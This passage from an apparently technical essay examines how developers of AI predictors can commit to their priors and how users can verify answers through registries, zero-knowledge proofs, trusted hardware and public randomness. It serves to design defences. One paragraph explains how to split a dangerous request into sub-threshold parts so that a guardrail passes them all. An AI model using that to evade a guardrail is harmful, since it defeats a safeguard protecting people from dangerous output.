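A registry for predictors would need stricter rules. If developers could choose among several registries, they could hide spare priors in the ones that nobody checked. Customers would have to refuse answers from any predictor outside a single agreed registry, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. The registry would also have to allow only one current prior for each product and verify identities, so that one company couldn't register under several names. If a developer failed to open an entry, readers could assume the worst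 about that entry, as in Kasy and Spiess's rule for missing trial results.

Haber and Stornetta suggested time-stamping a daily log of all company documents, and the same method could help expose discarded training runs. A developer who logged every run at its start, before knowing which would give convenient answers, could not later deny having done the others. This works only if the developer has to log every run, for example because an auditor compares the log with the company's computing bills.

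Automatic opening requires somebody who can open the entry without the author's help, and that person could read it early. George can technically do this with claims on the site. Encryption that unlocks itself at a set time would avoid this problem, but George considers it too immature to use.

### Publish, seal or deposit?

A developer can publish the full registration, seal it behind a hash, or deposit it with a trusted party such as a regulator.

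| Method | Who can examine the prior before relying on answers | Whom users must trust | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone | Nobody in particular, but somebody must read it | Rivals and attackers can read it too |
| Seal | Nobody outside the company | The developer, until the opening | A slant goes unnoticed while people use the answers |
| Deposit | The trusted party | The trusted party's skill and independence | The party misses a slant, leaks the text or colludes |

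Sealing suits forecasts better than priors. A public forecast may change the event it predicts, and readers usually lose little by waiting to see whether a sealed forecast was right. But a prior affects the predictor's answers from the first day. If the prior stays sealed for as long as the company sells the predictor, customers will have acted on all the answers before anyone can examine it.

Companies do have legitimate secrets. Haber and Stornetta point out that a timestamp can prove who had an idea first without disclosing it, and suggest the formula for Coca-Cola as an example. The liver-injury company might have spent millions investigating its 40 earlier drugs, and publishing those case files would give the results to its rivals. It has a much weaker reason to hide the three percentages it derived from them. Balan and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer publishes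 a commitment and opens it only to a regulator. Because the hash is public, the company and the regulator can't later replace the text, even if they work together, though they could still agree to overlook a slant in it.

In some fields, the risk of misuse is a better reason for secrecy. A toxicity predictor may contain a detailed list of ways chemicals injure people, which a poisoner could use. With a hash tree, the developer can publish the entries about ordinary medicines and reveal the dangerous ones only to the regulator, who can check that the entries add up to a complete prior with no duplicates.

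Outsiders may also tailor their questions to a guardrail whose rules they know. The guardrail in the earlier example withholds an answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5. Someone who knows this threshold could split a dangerous request into ten parts that each add 0.49. If the guardrail checks each part separately, it releases all ten, and together they raise the probability of harm from 1 per cent to about 58 per cent. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, but a patient attacker can estimate it from which requests the system refuses. Secrecy also hides the flaw from outside researchers who might report it, but not from the developer, who can exploit it.

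The case for secrecy is therefore strong for some case files and dangerous hypotheses, weaker for thresholds, and weakest for the prior's main numbers. A developer could publish everything by default and seal only named items, giving a reason and an opening date for each. A regulator would receive the full text, including the sealed items, from the start.

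## How can a user check that an answer came from the committed model?

Even a regulator with the liver-injury company's full registration can't tell which network answers the company's customers, because the company could commit to one network and run another. Qu, Sun and colleagues worry in *zkGPT* about providers who secretly run a smaller model to save money. A developer who wants to steer answers could make the same swap.

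Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement that a user wants to verify as:

y = F(W, x, r)

W is the network's weights, which must match the published commitment. x is the input, r is the seed for any random choices, and y is the answer. F is the calculation that produces y from W, x and r. The check does not cover anything the developer does outside F.

### Running the model again

If the developer publishes the weights, a user can hash them and compare the result with the commitment, then run the network on the same input and see whether the answer matches. This takes about as much computation as producing the answer did, and any laboratory with suitable hardware can do it for the user.

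Rounding makes this check difficult. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they handle together. Two correct runs of the same network can therefore give results that differ in the last digits.

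A small rounding difference can grow in generated text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on different text. A Predictor that returns one number would usually be off by only a tiny amount, but an Explainer that writes out hypotheses could produce a different set, which might change the final probability noticeably.

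Allen and colleagues describe two remedies, Verde and TAO. Verde fixes the order of operations so that different machines produce identical results. TAO lets machines run the operations differently and accepts a result if every operation stays within a tolerance that TAO's designers measured beforehand. A developer using TAO would also have to register the tolerances, because a loose tolerance can allow more than one answer to pass.

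*TOPLOC* makes a similar comparison using fingerprints of the network's internal values. The server stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker who has the model recomputes the values and compares them with the stored fingerprints. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different processors.

Re-execution can also settle disputes between two servers that report different answers. Each server commits to the state of its memory after every step. A referee compares the two states at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The referee then repeats the comparison within that half. In a calculation of a trillion steps, about 40 halvings narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the referee can check directly. This works only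 if at least one server is honest and both have the weights and the input.

Customers of a closed model don't have its weights. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that they also lack the hidden prompts and the seed. A regulator who holds the deposited weights could rerun a random sample of answers for them if the company also hands over the full inputs and seeds.

### Hardware that vouches for a program

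Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to stop even the machine's owner from altering or reading the program that runs there. The company could use one as follows:

1. The chip hashes the program and loads it into the isolated area.
2. The program hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the public commitment.
3. The program calculates the answer.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the program's hash to the input and the answer, using a key protected by the hardware.

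Customers can check the secure chip's signature without seeing the model's weights. The chip does its ordinary arithmetic and nobody repeats the calculation, so rounding doesn't cause problems. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates the runtime overhead of secure hardware as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high.

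In exchange, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and on the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through clues such as timing), which Allen and colleagues call a recurring problem. The guarantee also covers only certain graphics processors, not Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. The chip maker is still more neutral than the liver-injury company, since it has no stake in what the predictor reports about a drug. But the company physically controls the machine, so customers also rely on the chip to resist tampering by the company.

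### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company could use one to prove that the committed weights produced the answer while keeping those weights secret, and customers wouldn't have to trust a chip maker.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. A checker picks two random numbers after seeing the claim, say 3 and 5, and treats them as a column:

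- The second matrix times (3, 5) gives (45, 61), and the first matrix times (45, 61) gives (167, 379).
- The reported matrix times (3, 5) gives (167, 384).

The results differ, so the claim is false. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. Solberg uses a more elaborate random test, called sumcheck, together with public tables for steps other than multiplication. The prover must derive the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, which keeps it from choosing convenient ones and lets anyone check the proof later.

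These proofs work with whole numbers, so the developer must convert the network to integer arithmetic. The conversion changes some answers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, has the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. A proof about the integer version doesn't apply to the original, so the developer has to commit to the integer version and use it to answer customers, after testing whether the conversion has made its probabilities worse.

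#### What a proof costs in 2026

Proving has become much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times for the DeepProve system on the much older GPT-2 models, without a graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a model that has 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them per token. The hardware differs from row to row, so the times are only roughly comparable.

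| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion weights | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | One query | 388 seconds |
| Solberg's system | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Solberg's system | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
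| FlashProve, described by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds |

Another approach is to prove each part of the network's computation separately. *NanoZK* (2026) does this with proofs of under 4 kilobytes per part. However, its experiments used small layers, at most 768 numbers wide, and proving half of such a layer still took about 6.3 seconds.

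Generating one of Solberg's proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for graphics processors. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds without a copy of the model. However, the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends the system for open models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. According to Song, generating them takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the same text.

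Whether proving an answer is practical depends on the question. The liver-injury company registered 100 hypothesis sets per question. If each set took a request of 4,096 tokens to a model the size of Solberg's, proving one answer would cost $6.40 and occupy a graphics processor for about two and a half hours. That is trivial for a decision about whether to approve a drug, but too slow for a guardrail that has to vet every message in a conversation.

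### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the work by checking only a small part of the calculation. After answering, the server publishes a commitment to the value of every neuron in the network. The user then chooses one output neuron at random. The server reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.

Suppose a neuron's inputs are 2 and 3, its weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and it passes on any positive total unchanged. Its value should be 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the user rejects the answer if the server committed to 0.7. If the server committed to 0.4, the user picks one of the inputs at random, checks how the server calculated that value, and continues backwards to the original question. Checking isolated neurons works less well, because two models often have similar values in their early layers and differ mainly in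 the late ones.

The server needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its values for the model that took zkLLM 388 seconds. The proof is 3.4 megabytes, and checking it takes about 12 milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the method could tell similar models apart by comparing the chat and base versions of Llama 2, whose weights differ by about 5 per cent. The mismatch along the random paths averaged 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last, which was enough to distinguish the two models throughout.

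This is good evidence that the method detects a substituted model, because a different model changes values almost everywhere. But a path can miss a small, local change, and Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against a fully dishonest server as an open problem for language models. The proof also reveals some of the weights.

Song's system checks random blocks of the calculation and random tokens of the answer, and is designed to hide the weights. It allows each block a small rounding error, so it works with a provider's normal software and doesn't need an integer version. Proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

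Song chose these limits to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects most of the calculation. Steering an answer may affect much less of it. Changing "48 per cent" to "29 per cent" could mean changing only a token or two, and Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. For a predictor whose whole answer is one number, a full proof or a complete rerun is therefore much stronger evidence than a spot check.

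### Where the proof stops

The liver-injury company could steer an answer and still give the customer a valid proof. In its registration, the company promises to give the network a drug's complete trial record. If it instead supplies a summary that leaves out two injured patients, the proof is still valid because the network's calculation is correct for that input. The customer can detect the omission only if the input is public or the proof also covers how the company's software assembled the input.

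Existing systems differ in what their proofs cover. Solberg's proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and the random choice of tokens. The customer supplies a number that helps determine the random seed, so the provider can't pick a seed that suits it. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, its default setting checks only one token per proof, and a reply that the provider cuts short passes as a complete one. Song's proof covers hidden prompts, inserted documents and the sampling rule. It doesn't show whether an inserted document is true, and it doesn't cover text that another model wrote unless the provider commits to that model too.

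For the Scientist AI, a proof would have to cover the computation in every component and the code that connects them. If it covered only the Predictor, the company could still discard an unwelcome hypothesis set from the Explainer or adjust the final average in the Scaffold. A withheld answer comes with no proof, so customers would still depend on the company's promise to publish refusals.

Even a proof that covered all of this would show only that the committed system produced the answer, not that the system's prior was neutral. If the company had excluded the older trials before registering, it could have proved that the resulting answer of 29 per cent came from the committed system as easily as it could have proved the same of 48 per cent.

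### Proving how the weights arose

When a network has learned its prior, users may want to know what it learned from. A complete proof of training would establish:

W = Train(D, P, s)

The weights W would have to be exactly what the program P produces from the dataset D and the seed s, and all four would have to match earlier commitments. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for decision trees. A decision tree sorts records by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's enzyme level is above 40, and gives each record a number. The XGBoost program adds up the numbers from many such trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

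Their proof checks the finished trees instead of repeating the training. It works out where each record ends up and uses this to calculate how well every possible question would have separated the records. It then confirms that each tree uses the best question at each point and that its final numbers follow from the data. With 100 trees, this took 19 minutes for 569 breast-cancer records and 53 minutes for tens of thousands of forest records on a fast network. The two sides exchanged between 52 and 154 gigabytes. The person checking has to take part while the proof runs, so the result can't simply be posted on a website for others to verify.

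Melissaris and colleagues prove that a committed set of trees is the output of their version of XGBoost on a committed dataset, with public settings such as the number of trees. This version makes no random choices, so the statement they prove includes no seed, and the company can't train repeatedly and keep the most convenient result unless it changes the data or the settings. But the proof doesn't show where the data came from or what the company left out. Melissaris and colleagues note that it takes an additional proof to show that a dataset follows a rule, such as using only approved sources.

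#### A proof of training that proves a test score

Training is much harder to prove for large neural networks, because they learn through many small adjustments and a proof has to cover each one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving the 200,000 steps that the liver-injury company registered would take more than five years, even for a network that small.

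The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but Liang and colleagues prove something else:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer proves what score the committed weights achieve on those texts, without revealing the weights.

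Liang and colleagues estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using texts of 512 tokens. They added up separate measurements of the main operations rather than timing a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer has to do this only once.

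The proof establishes that v = L(f(W, S)), where f is the network, W is its weights, S is the auditor's texts, L is the scoring rule and v is the score. This equation doesn't include the training data, training program or seed, so weights edited by hand would pass if they scored well enough. In Peng and colleagues' terms, this is verifiable testing rather than verifiable training. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a guarantee of a model's origins. The proof is useful for a predictor because the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, and so can't adjust the weights to suit them.

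For now, the practical way to check how a large network was produced is to train it again. According to Allen and colleagues, one method repeats the training exactly by calculating at higher precision and recording selected rounding decisions. The auditor needs the training data and about as much computing power as the developer used, which may be reasonable for a small specialist predictor but not for one of the largest models.

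A developer could train 50 networks with different seeds, produce a valid proof of training for each, and publish only the most convenient one. The seed should therefore come from a source the developer doesn't control, such as a public lottery drawn after the developer commits to the data and code. A proof of training would then let outsiders examine a dataset and a program instead of billions of weights, though they would still have to judge whether the developer chose the data fairly.

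## Can a prior be steered before it is committed?

A company that trains 50 networks and publishes the most convenient one has steered the answers before committing to anything. The liver-injury company can expect questions about its own drugs, so it can run every candidate on those questions and register the one whose answers it likes best. Its gain depends on how many candidates it tries and how much their answers differ.

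### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose the candidates are equally accurate overall, but their answers to one question vary around 50 per cent. Assume the answers are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, where 50 per cent is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that about two thirds of them fall between 43 and 57 per cent. The table shows how high the highest answer a developer finds would be on average.

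| Candidates tried | Highest, in standard deviations | Highest, in log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 81% |

The gains from adding candidates shrink quickly, because the average highest value among N candidates can't exceed 0.3 × √(2 ln N). But a small gain is enough when an answer only has to cross a threshold. If the candidates' answers centre on a 15 per cent risk and a guardrail blocks any drug above 10 per cent, about one candidate in 16 lets the drug through.

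Steering many answers at once is harder. Suppose the company wants particular answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and each candidate has an independent 50% chance of giving the wanted answer to each question. A candidate gives all 20 with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so the company needs to try about a million candidates on average. Partial success takes far fewer candidates, since the best of 1,000 typically gives 17 of the 20.

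These figures assume blind selection, in which the company changes something like the random seed without controlling how the answers change. A company that can set the weights however it likes doesn't need a million attempts, because it can train the network on the 20 answers it wants. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search among equally accurate models for one with a desired property, such as less discrimination. The same methods could find one that makes favorable predictions about the company's drugs. A proof of training helps because it restricts the company to models its registered recipe can produce.

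### Counting the possible answers

A specification of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ forms, and each form gives one pattern of answers. A developer with 10 bits of choice can therefore reach at most 1,024 of the roughly one million patterns for 20 yes-or-no questions. More generally, a developer with n bits of choice can reach at most a fraction 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ of the patterns for m such questions, when m is larger than n.

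A short handwritten prior often leaves even less room than this. The liver-injury company's prior consists of three percentages. To one decimal place, the company can set them in 501,501 ways, or just under 19 bits. Suppose customers ask whether each of 20 drugs is more likely than not to be the main cause of the injuries in its trials. The possible priors form a triangle, because the three percentages add up to 100. For each drug, a straight line across the triangle separates the priors that give "yes" from those that give "no". Twenty lines cut a triangle into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, where 190 is the number of pairs of lines that can cross. The company can therefore get at most 211 patterns of answers, however finely it adjusts the percentages.

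A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, so the argument gives no useful limit if the company can choose the weights freely. If the company has to follow a registered recipe, only the bits needed to specify the recipe's free choices count. A company that may exclude any subset of the 40 earlier drugs can choose among 2⁴⁰ datasets, about a trillion, while one that may choose only a cut-off year has a few dozen options.

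The counting argument limits only the variety of answer patterns, and one general slant can still move many related answers together. "No" to all 20 questions is a single pattern, which the company can get by lowering one number, the prior that a drug is to blame. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gives an example in which a language model called Mistral labelled the stance of texts about abortion. The model labelled 37.1 per cent of the texts as "against" when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9 per cent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The figure in the reference labels was 67.5 per cent.

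A general slant would also make rivals' drugs look safer, which is a drawback for the company. It is also easier to detect, since an auditor can test for it on any drug with a known record. To favour an arbitrary 20 drugs out of 100 and treat the other 80 fairly, the company would need about 69 bits of choice. But if its 20 drugs are the only ones from a particular chemical family, one innocent-looking rule about that family would be enough.

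### How much do equally good models disagree?

Statisticians call a collection of models that are about equally accurate but give different answers in individual cases a Rashomon set. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier researchers found that these models disagree especially near decision boundaries, where a small change turns a refusal into an approval.

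Large language models also disagree more than their scores suggest. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar scores gave different answers to between 16 and 66 per cent of the questions. Among the models that got more than 60 per cent right, the range was 16 to 38 per cent.

To show why this matters, Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new antibiotic. The drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7. Three imaginary AI systems read the patients' records and noted who had the side effect:

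| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in 15% of records | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

The second and third systems have almost the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. A company could truthfully advertise the second as 93.6 per cent accurate.

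Yang and Wang also used real studies. In a trial of a reading programme, the estimated effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 based on human graders' scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models graded the same essays. In a study of Russian state television, the choice of model could reverse the conclusion about whether broadcasters linked officials more with good or bad economic news.

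These models came from different developers, so the figures probably overstate what one company could gain by changing only a seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found language modelling largely stable across seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that individual predictions varied significantly when the seed changed during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Neither paper measured the scatter in log-odds for a predictor of drug injuries, so an auditor would have to, though this may not take many models. In experiments for *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models came close to showing the full disagreement among about 2 million, as long as the set varied both the training data and the settings.

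#### LLM hacking

A developer can also steer the prior through the choice of prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied what happens when social scientists use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the human labels as correct.

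For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3 per cent. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference in 69.7 per cent of cases and hide a true one in 68.1 per cent. Each task had at most 126 combinations, which is less than seven bits of choice.

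The results don't apply directly to a committed predictor. In this study, a dishonest researcher could use a different combination for each hypothesis, whereas a developer has to register one configuration for every question. The developer must also choose it before customers ask their questions, though it can test configurations on the questions it expects. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering all choices of model and prompt and reporting results from every registered combination.

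Prompts that mean the same thing can give different results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave each model 64 prompts and found that the answers generally varied more on texts that people also disagreed about. A developer can therefore steer a prior most by choosing the prompt's wording on contested questions, where outsiders also find it hardest to say that an answer is wrong.

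### Constants meant to be above suspicion

Cryptographers have long faced this problem. Much of the encryption on the internet uses an elliptic curve, an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b with constants that everyone shares. A standards body chooses the constants, and users worry that it might pick a curve with a weakness that only it knows about. Designers have tried to remove this suspicion by using "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", such as the digits of π, which nobody could have invented for the purpose.

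Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, examined how much protection this gives. They wrote their paper as mock advice to a saboteur who knows of a weakness that affects a small share ε of acceptable curves. According to *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016), a saboteur who can choose among N curves finds a weak one with this probability:

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

For a one-in-a-million weakness and a million candidates, the probability is 63 per cent.

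Some standards derive a constant by hashing a published seed and call the result "verifiably random". Users can check the hash but not whether the seed was random. A saboteur can try seed after seed until one gives a weak curve. Bernstein and colleagues searched for constants that begin with the characters BADA55EC, a harmless stand-in for a weakness that occurs about once in 4.3 billion attempts. They found one such curve in seven hours on 41 graphics processors. On its website, the group, which called itself the BADA55 Research Team, reports generating about 2⁵⁰ (roughly a million billion) hashed curves in two days and presents three that begin with those characters.

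A stricter approach derives the seed from a famous constant by a fixed procedure, as a German-led consortium called Brainpool did with π and e. But somebody has to choose the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues listed options that a standards body could easily defend:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Famous constant, or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
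| Length of the input and order of its bytes | 12 |
| How to get a second seed from the first | 8 |
| Which digits of the constant to use, and how to round them | about 3 |

No single row looks alarming, but multiplying them gives about 880,000 procedures, or roughly 2²⁰. The group searched these for a curve with "BADA55" somewhere in one of its constants, which has a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁷, and found several. They then wrote up one of the procedures, which starts from the cosine of 1, as if it were the natural choice, with a sensible explanation for each step. They report that people who see only one procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others were possible.

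Requiring a designer to choose the "smallest" constant that passes the tests limits their freedom less than one might expect, because they still decide what counts as smallest and which tests to apply. By one estimate, plausible variations on one such proposal from Microsoft give hundreds of thousands of elliptic curves. A predictor whose prior favours the "shortest" theory could have the same problem, because its designer decides what counts as shortest.

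Bernstein and colleagues also ran Brainpool's published procedure and found that it produced Brainpool's published curves only at the largest size. They saw no sign that anyone had publicly pointed out the mismatch. The consortium had described a slightly different procedure in a later document.

#### The seeds nobody could explain

In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of widely used elliptic curves with seeds that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. According to one story, an NSA mathematician had hashed a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the exact words. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that researchers at Anthropic found in October 2026 that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's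 clock in 1997 and 1998.

Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, calls the answer reassuring and notes that the doubt had eroded people's trust. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) adds that most researchers already trusted the curves. A little doubt remains because the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. A saboteur could also have searched through possible clock times, since a year has only about 32 million seconds. A dated record of the procedure, made before anyone ran it, would have prevented most of the argument.

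In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda gives a good reason to doubt that the NSA sabotaged the curves. The agency would have needed to know of a weakness affecting a very large class of curves, which nobody else had found in 25 years. This argument doesn't apply to AI predictors, because a developer needs no secret mathematics to find out which prior suits its products. It can run the predictor and look at the answers.

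### Taking the choice away from the developer

If the developer can't choose the seed, it can't search for a convenient one. Public randomness makes this possible. Protocol Labs' *Distributed randomness beacon* describes a service called drand, which more than 20 independent organisations run together so that no single member can manipulate the result. It produces random values at fixed intervals, and anyone can verify them, as Cloudflare explains in its documentation. The liver-injury company could use it as follows:

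1. The company registers its data, its code and every setting except the seed, and names a future drand value.
2. drand publishes that value at the scheduled time.
3. The company hashes the value together with the registration to get the seed, trains the network once, and publishes it.

The documentation for *future drand*, a tool built on the service, warns that everything that affects the outcome must be fixed before the random value exists, since anyone who can still change an input can search for a favourable result. It also notes that the values are safe only if the number of colluding operators stays below a set threshold. *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* warns that somebody might be able to manipulate random values taken from Bitcoin.

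With one seed from a public draw, the company's expected answer in the first example falls from 73 per cent to 50. But if the company can claim that a training run crashed and draw again whenever it dislikes the result, ten attempts raise the expected answer to 61 per cent. The registration should therefore require the company to repeat a failed run with the same seed. The company must also be unable to register 1,000 slightly different recipes for the same draw and keep one.

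Averaging gives further protection. If the company trains 100 networks from public seeds and averages their log-odds, the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.03. Even a company that could choose the best of 1,000 such averages would get a probability of only about 52 per cent. Averaging takes 100 training runs instead of one, which is practical for a small predictor but not for a very large one.

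Neither method removes a slant in the recipe. If the company excludes the older trials before registering, the answers will centre on 29 per cent rather than 48, whatever the seed. A public draw could also settle some of these choices. The company would list every defensible option for each item in the registration, and the draw would pick one. This would have defeated the BADA55 search, because a saboteur who needs one particular procedure out of 880,000 is very unlikely to draw it. The company could still slant the list, but outsiders can more easily add a missing option to a list than think of every alternative to a single choice.

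#### Defaults, rivals and surprises

The company can't have tuned a conventional default, such as the standard prior in a statistics program, to its own drugs, because somebody else chose it earlier for another purpose. However, most fields have several conventions. If ten items in a registration each had three respectable defaults, the company could choose among 59,049 combinations, which gives it nearly 16 bits of freedom. Valsorda thinks cryptographers overrate designs that claim to make only obvious choices, because no choice is objectively best and people can make a rational case for many. Defaults work better when an outside body publishes a complete set and the company has to accept all of it.

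Parties with opposing interests could also share the choice. The company and a patients' group could each commit to a secret number, reveal both, and combine them into a seed that neither controls. Or each could propose a prior, with one chosen by public draw. For choices that affect every answer, such as which trials to exclude, opponents have a strong reason to find a slant that a neutral reviewer might miss. But a rival drug company would want the company's drugs to look dangerous, so its proposals need as much scrutiny as the company's own. If only drug companies take part, they may all prefer a prior that makes side effects look rare.

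The remaining remedy is to make the developer commit before it can know what to rehearse. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested a version of this against LLM hacking in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher registers the prompts, the settings and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet at registration, the researcher can't tune the prompts on it.

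Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models compared the calories in 100 pairs of daily food diaries, where the second day was lower about half the time. A result counted as false if a model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53 per cent of pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a configuration gave a false result with one model, it did not give one with the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73 per cent overall. Repeating the test on the next model still blocked at least 60 per cent of false results if the researcher chose the configuration strategically. It detected genuine effects about as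 often as a repeat on the same model. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

The diary results suggest that searching gained the researcher very little. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 (24 per cent) gave a false result. Configurations that had worked on one model worked on the next 27 per cent of the time, barely above the overall rate. The remaining false results are largely due to the low threshold, since random guessing would reach 53 per cent on 100 pairs nearly a third of the time.

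The liver-injury company could apply the same idea by registering its recipe and then training on trial records that don't exist yet, or by adapting the next suitable model that another developer releases. Either way, it could no longer test candidates on its own drugs before committing. A regulator could also choose some of the questions after the commitment. These measures make it hard for the company to aim at particular answers, but it could still introduce a crude bias without testing it first. For example, an instruction to treat drugs as an unlikely cause of injury would probably affect the next model the same way as the current one.

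## What does publishing a learned prior reveal?

How much outsiders learn from a published prior depends on its form, which can be anything from three percentages to billions of network weights. If the liver-injury company registered an instruction to treat drugs as an unlikely cause of injury, any reader could spot it. A network trained on case files could have the same slant even though no single sentence or number in it reveals it.

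A handwritten prior is the easiest kind to inspect. A customer who sees the company's figures of 20, 50 and 30 per cent can check them against the 40 earlier drugs, put in different figures and recalculate every answer. The customer can also see that the program allows only three explanations. Learned priors can handle more complicated questions, but they are harder to check in this way.

### A prior written as a program

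A prior-data fitted network learns to make Bayesian predictions by practising on invented data. The developer writes the prior as a program that invents datasets, and the network learns only how to draw conclusions from them. The best-known example is TabPFN, which fills in missing entries in tables such as patient records. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they trained its second version:

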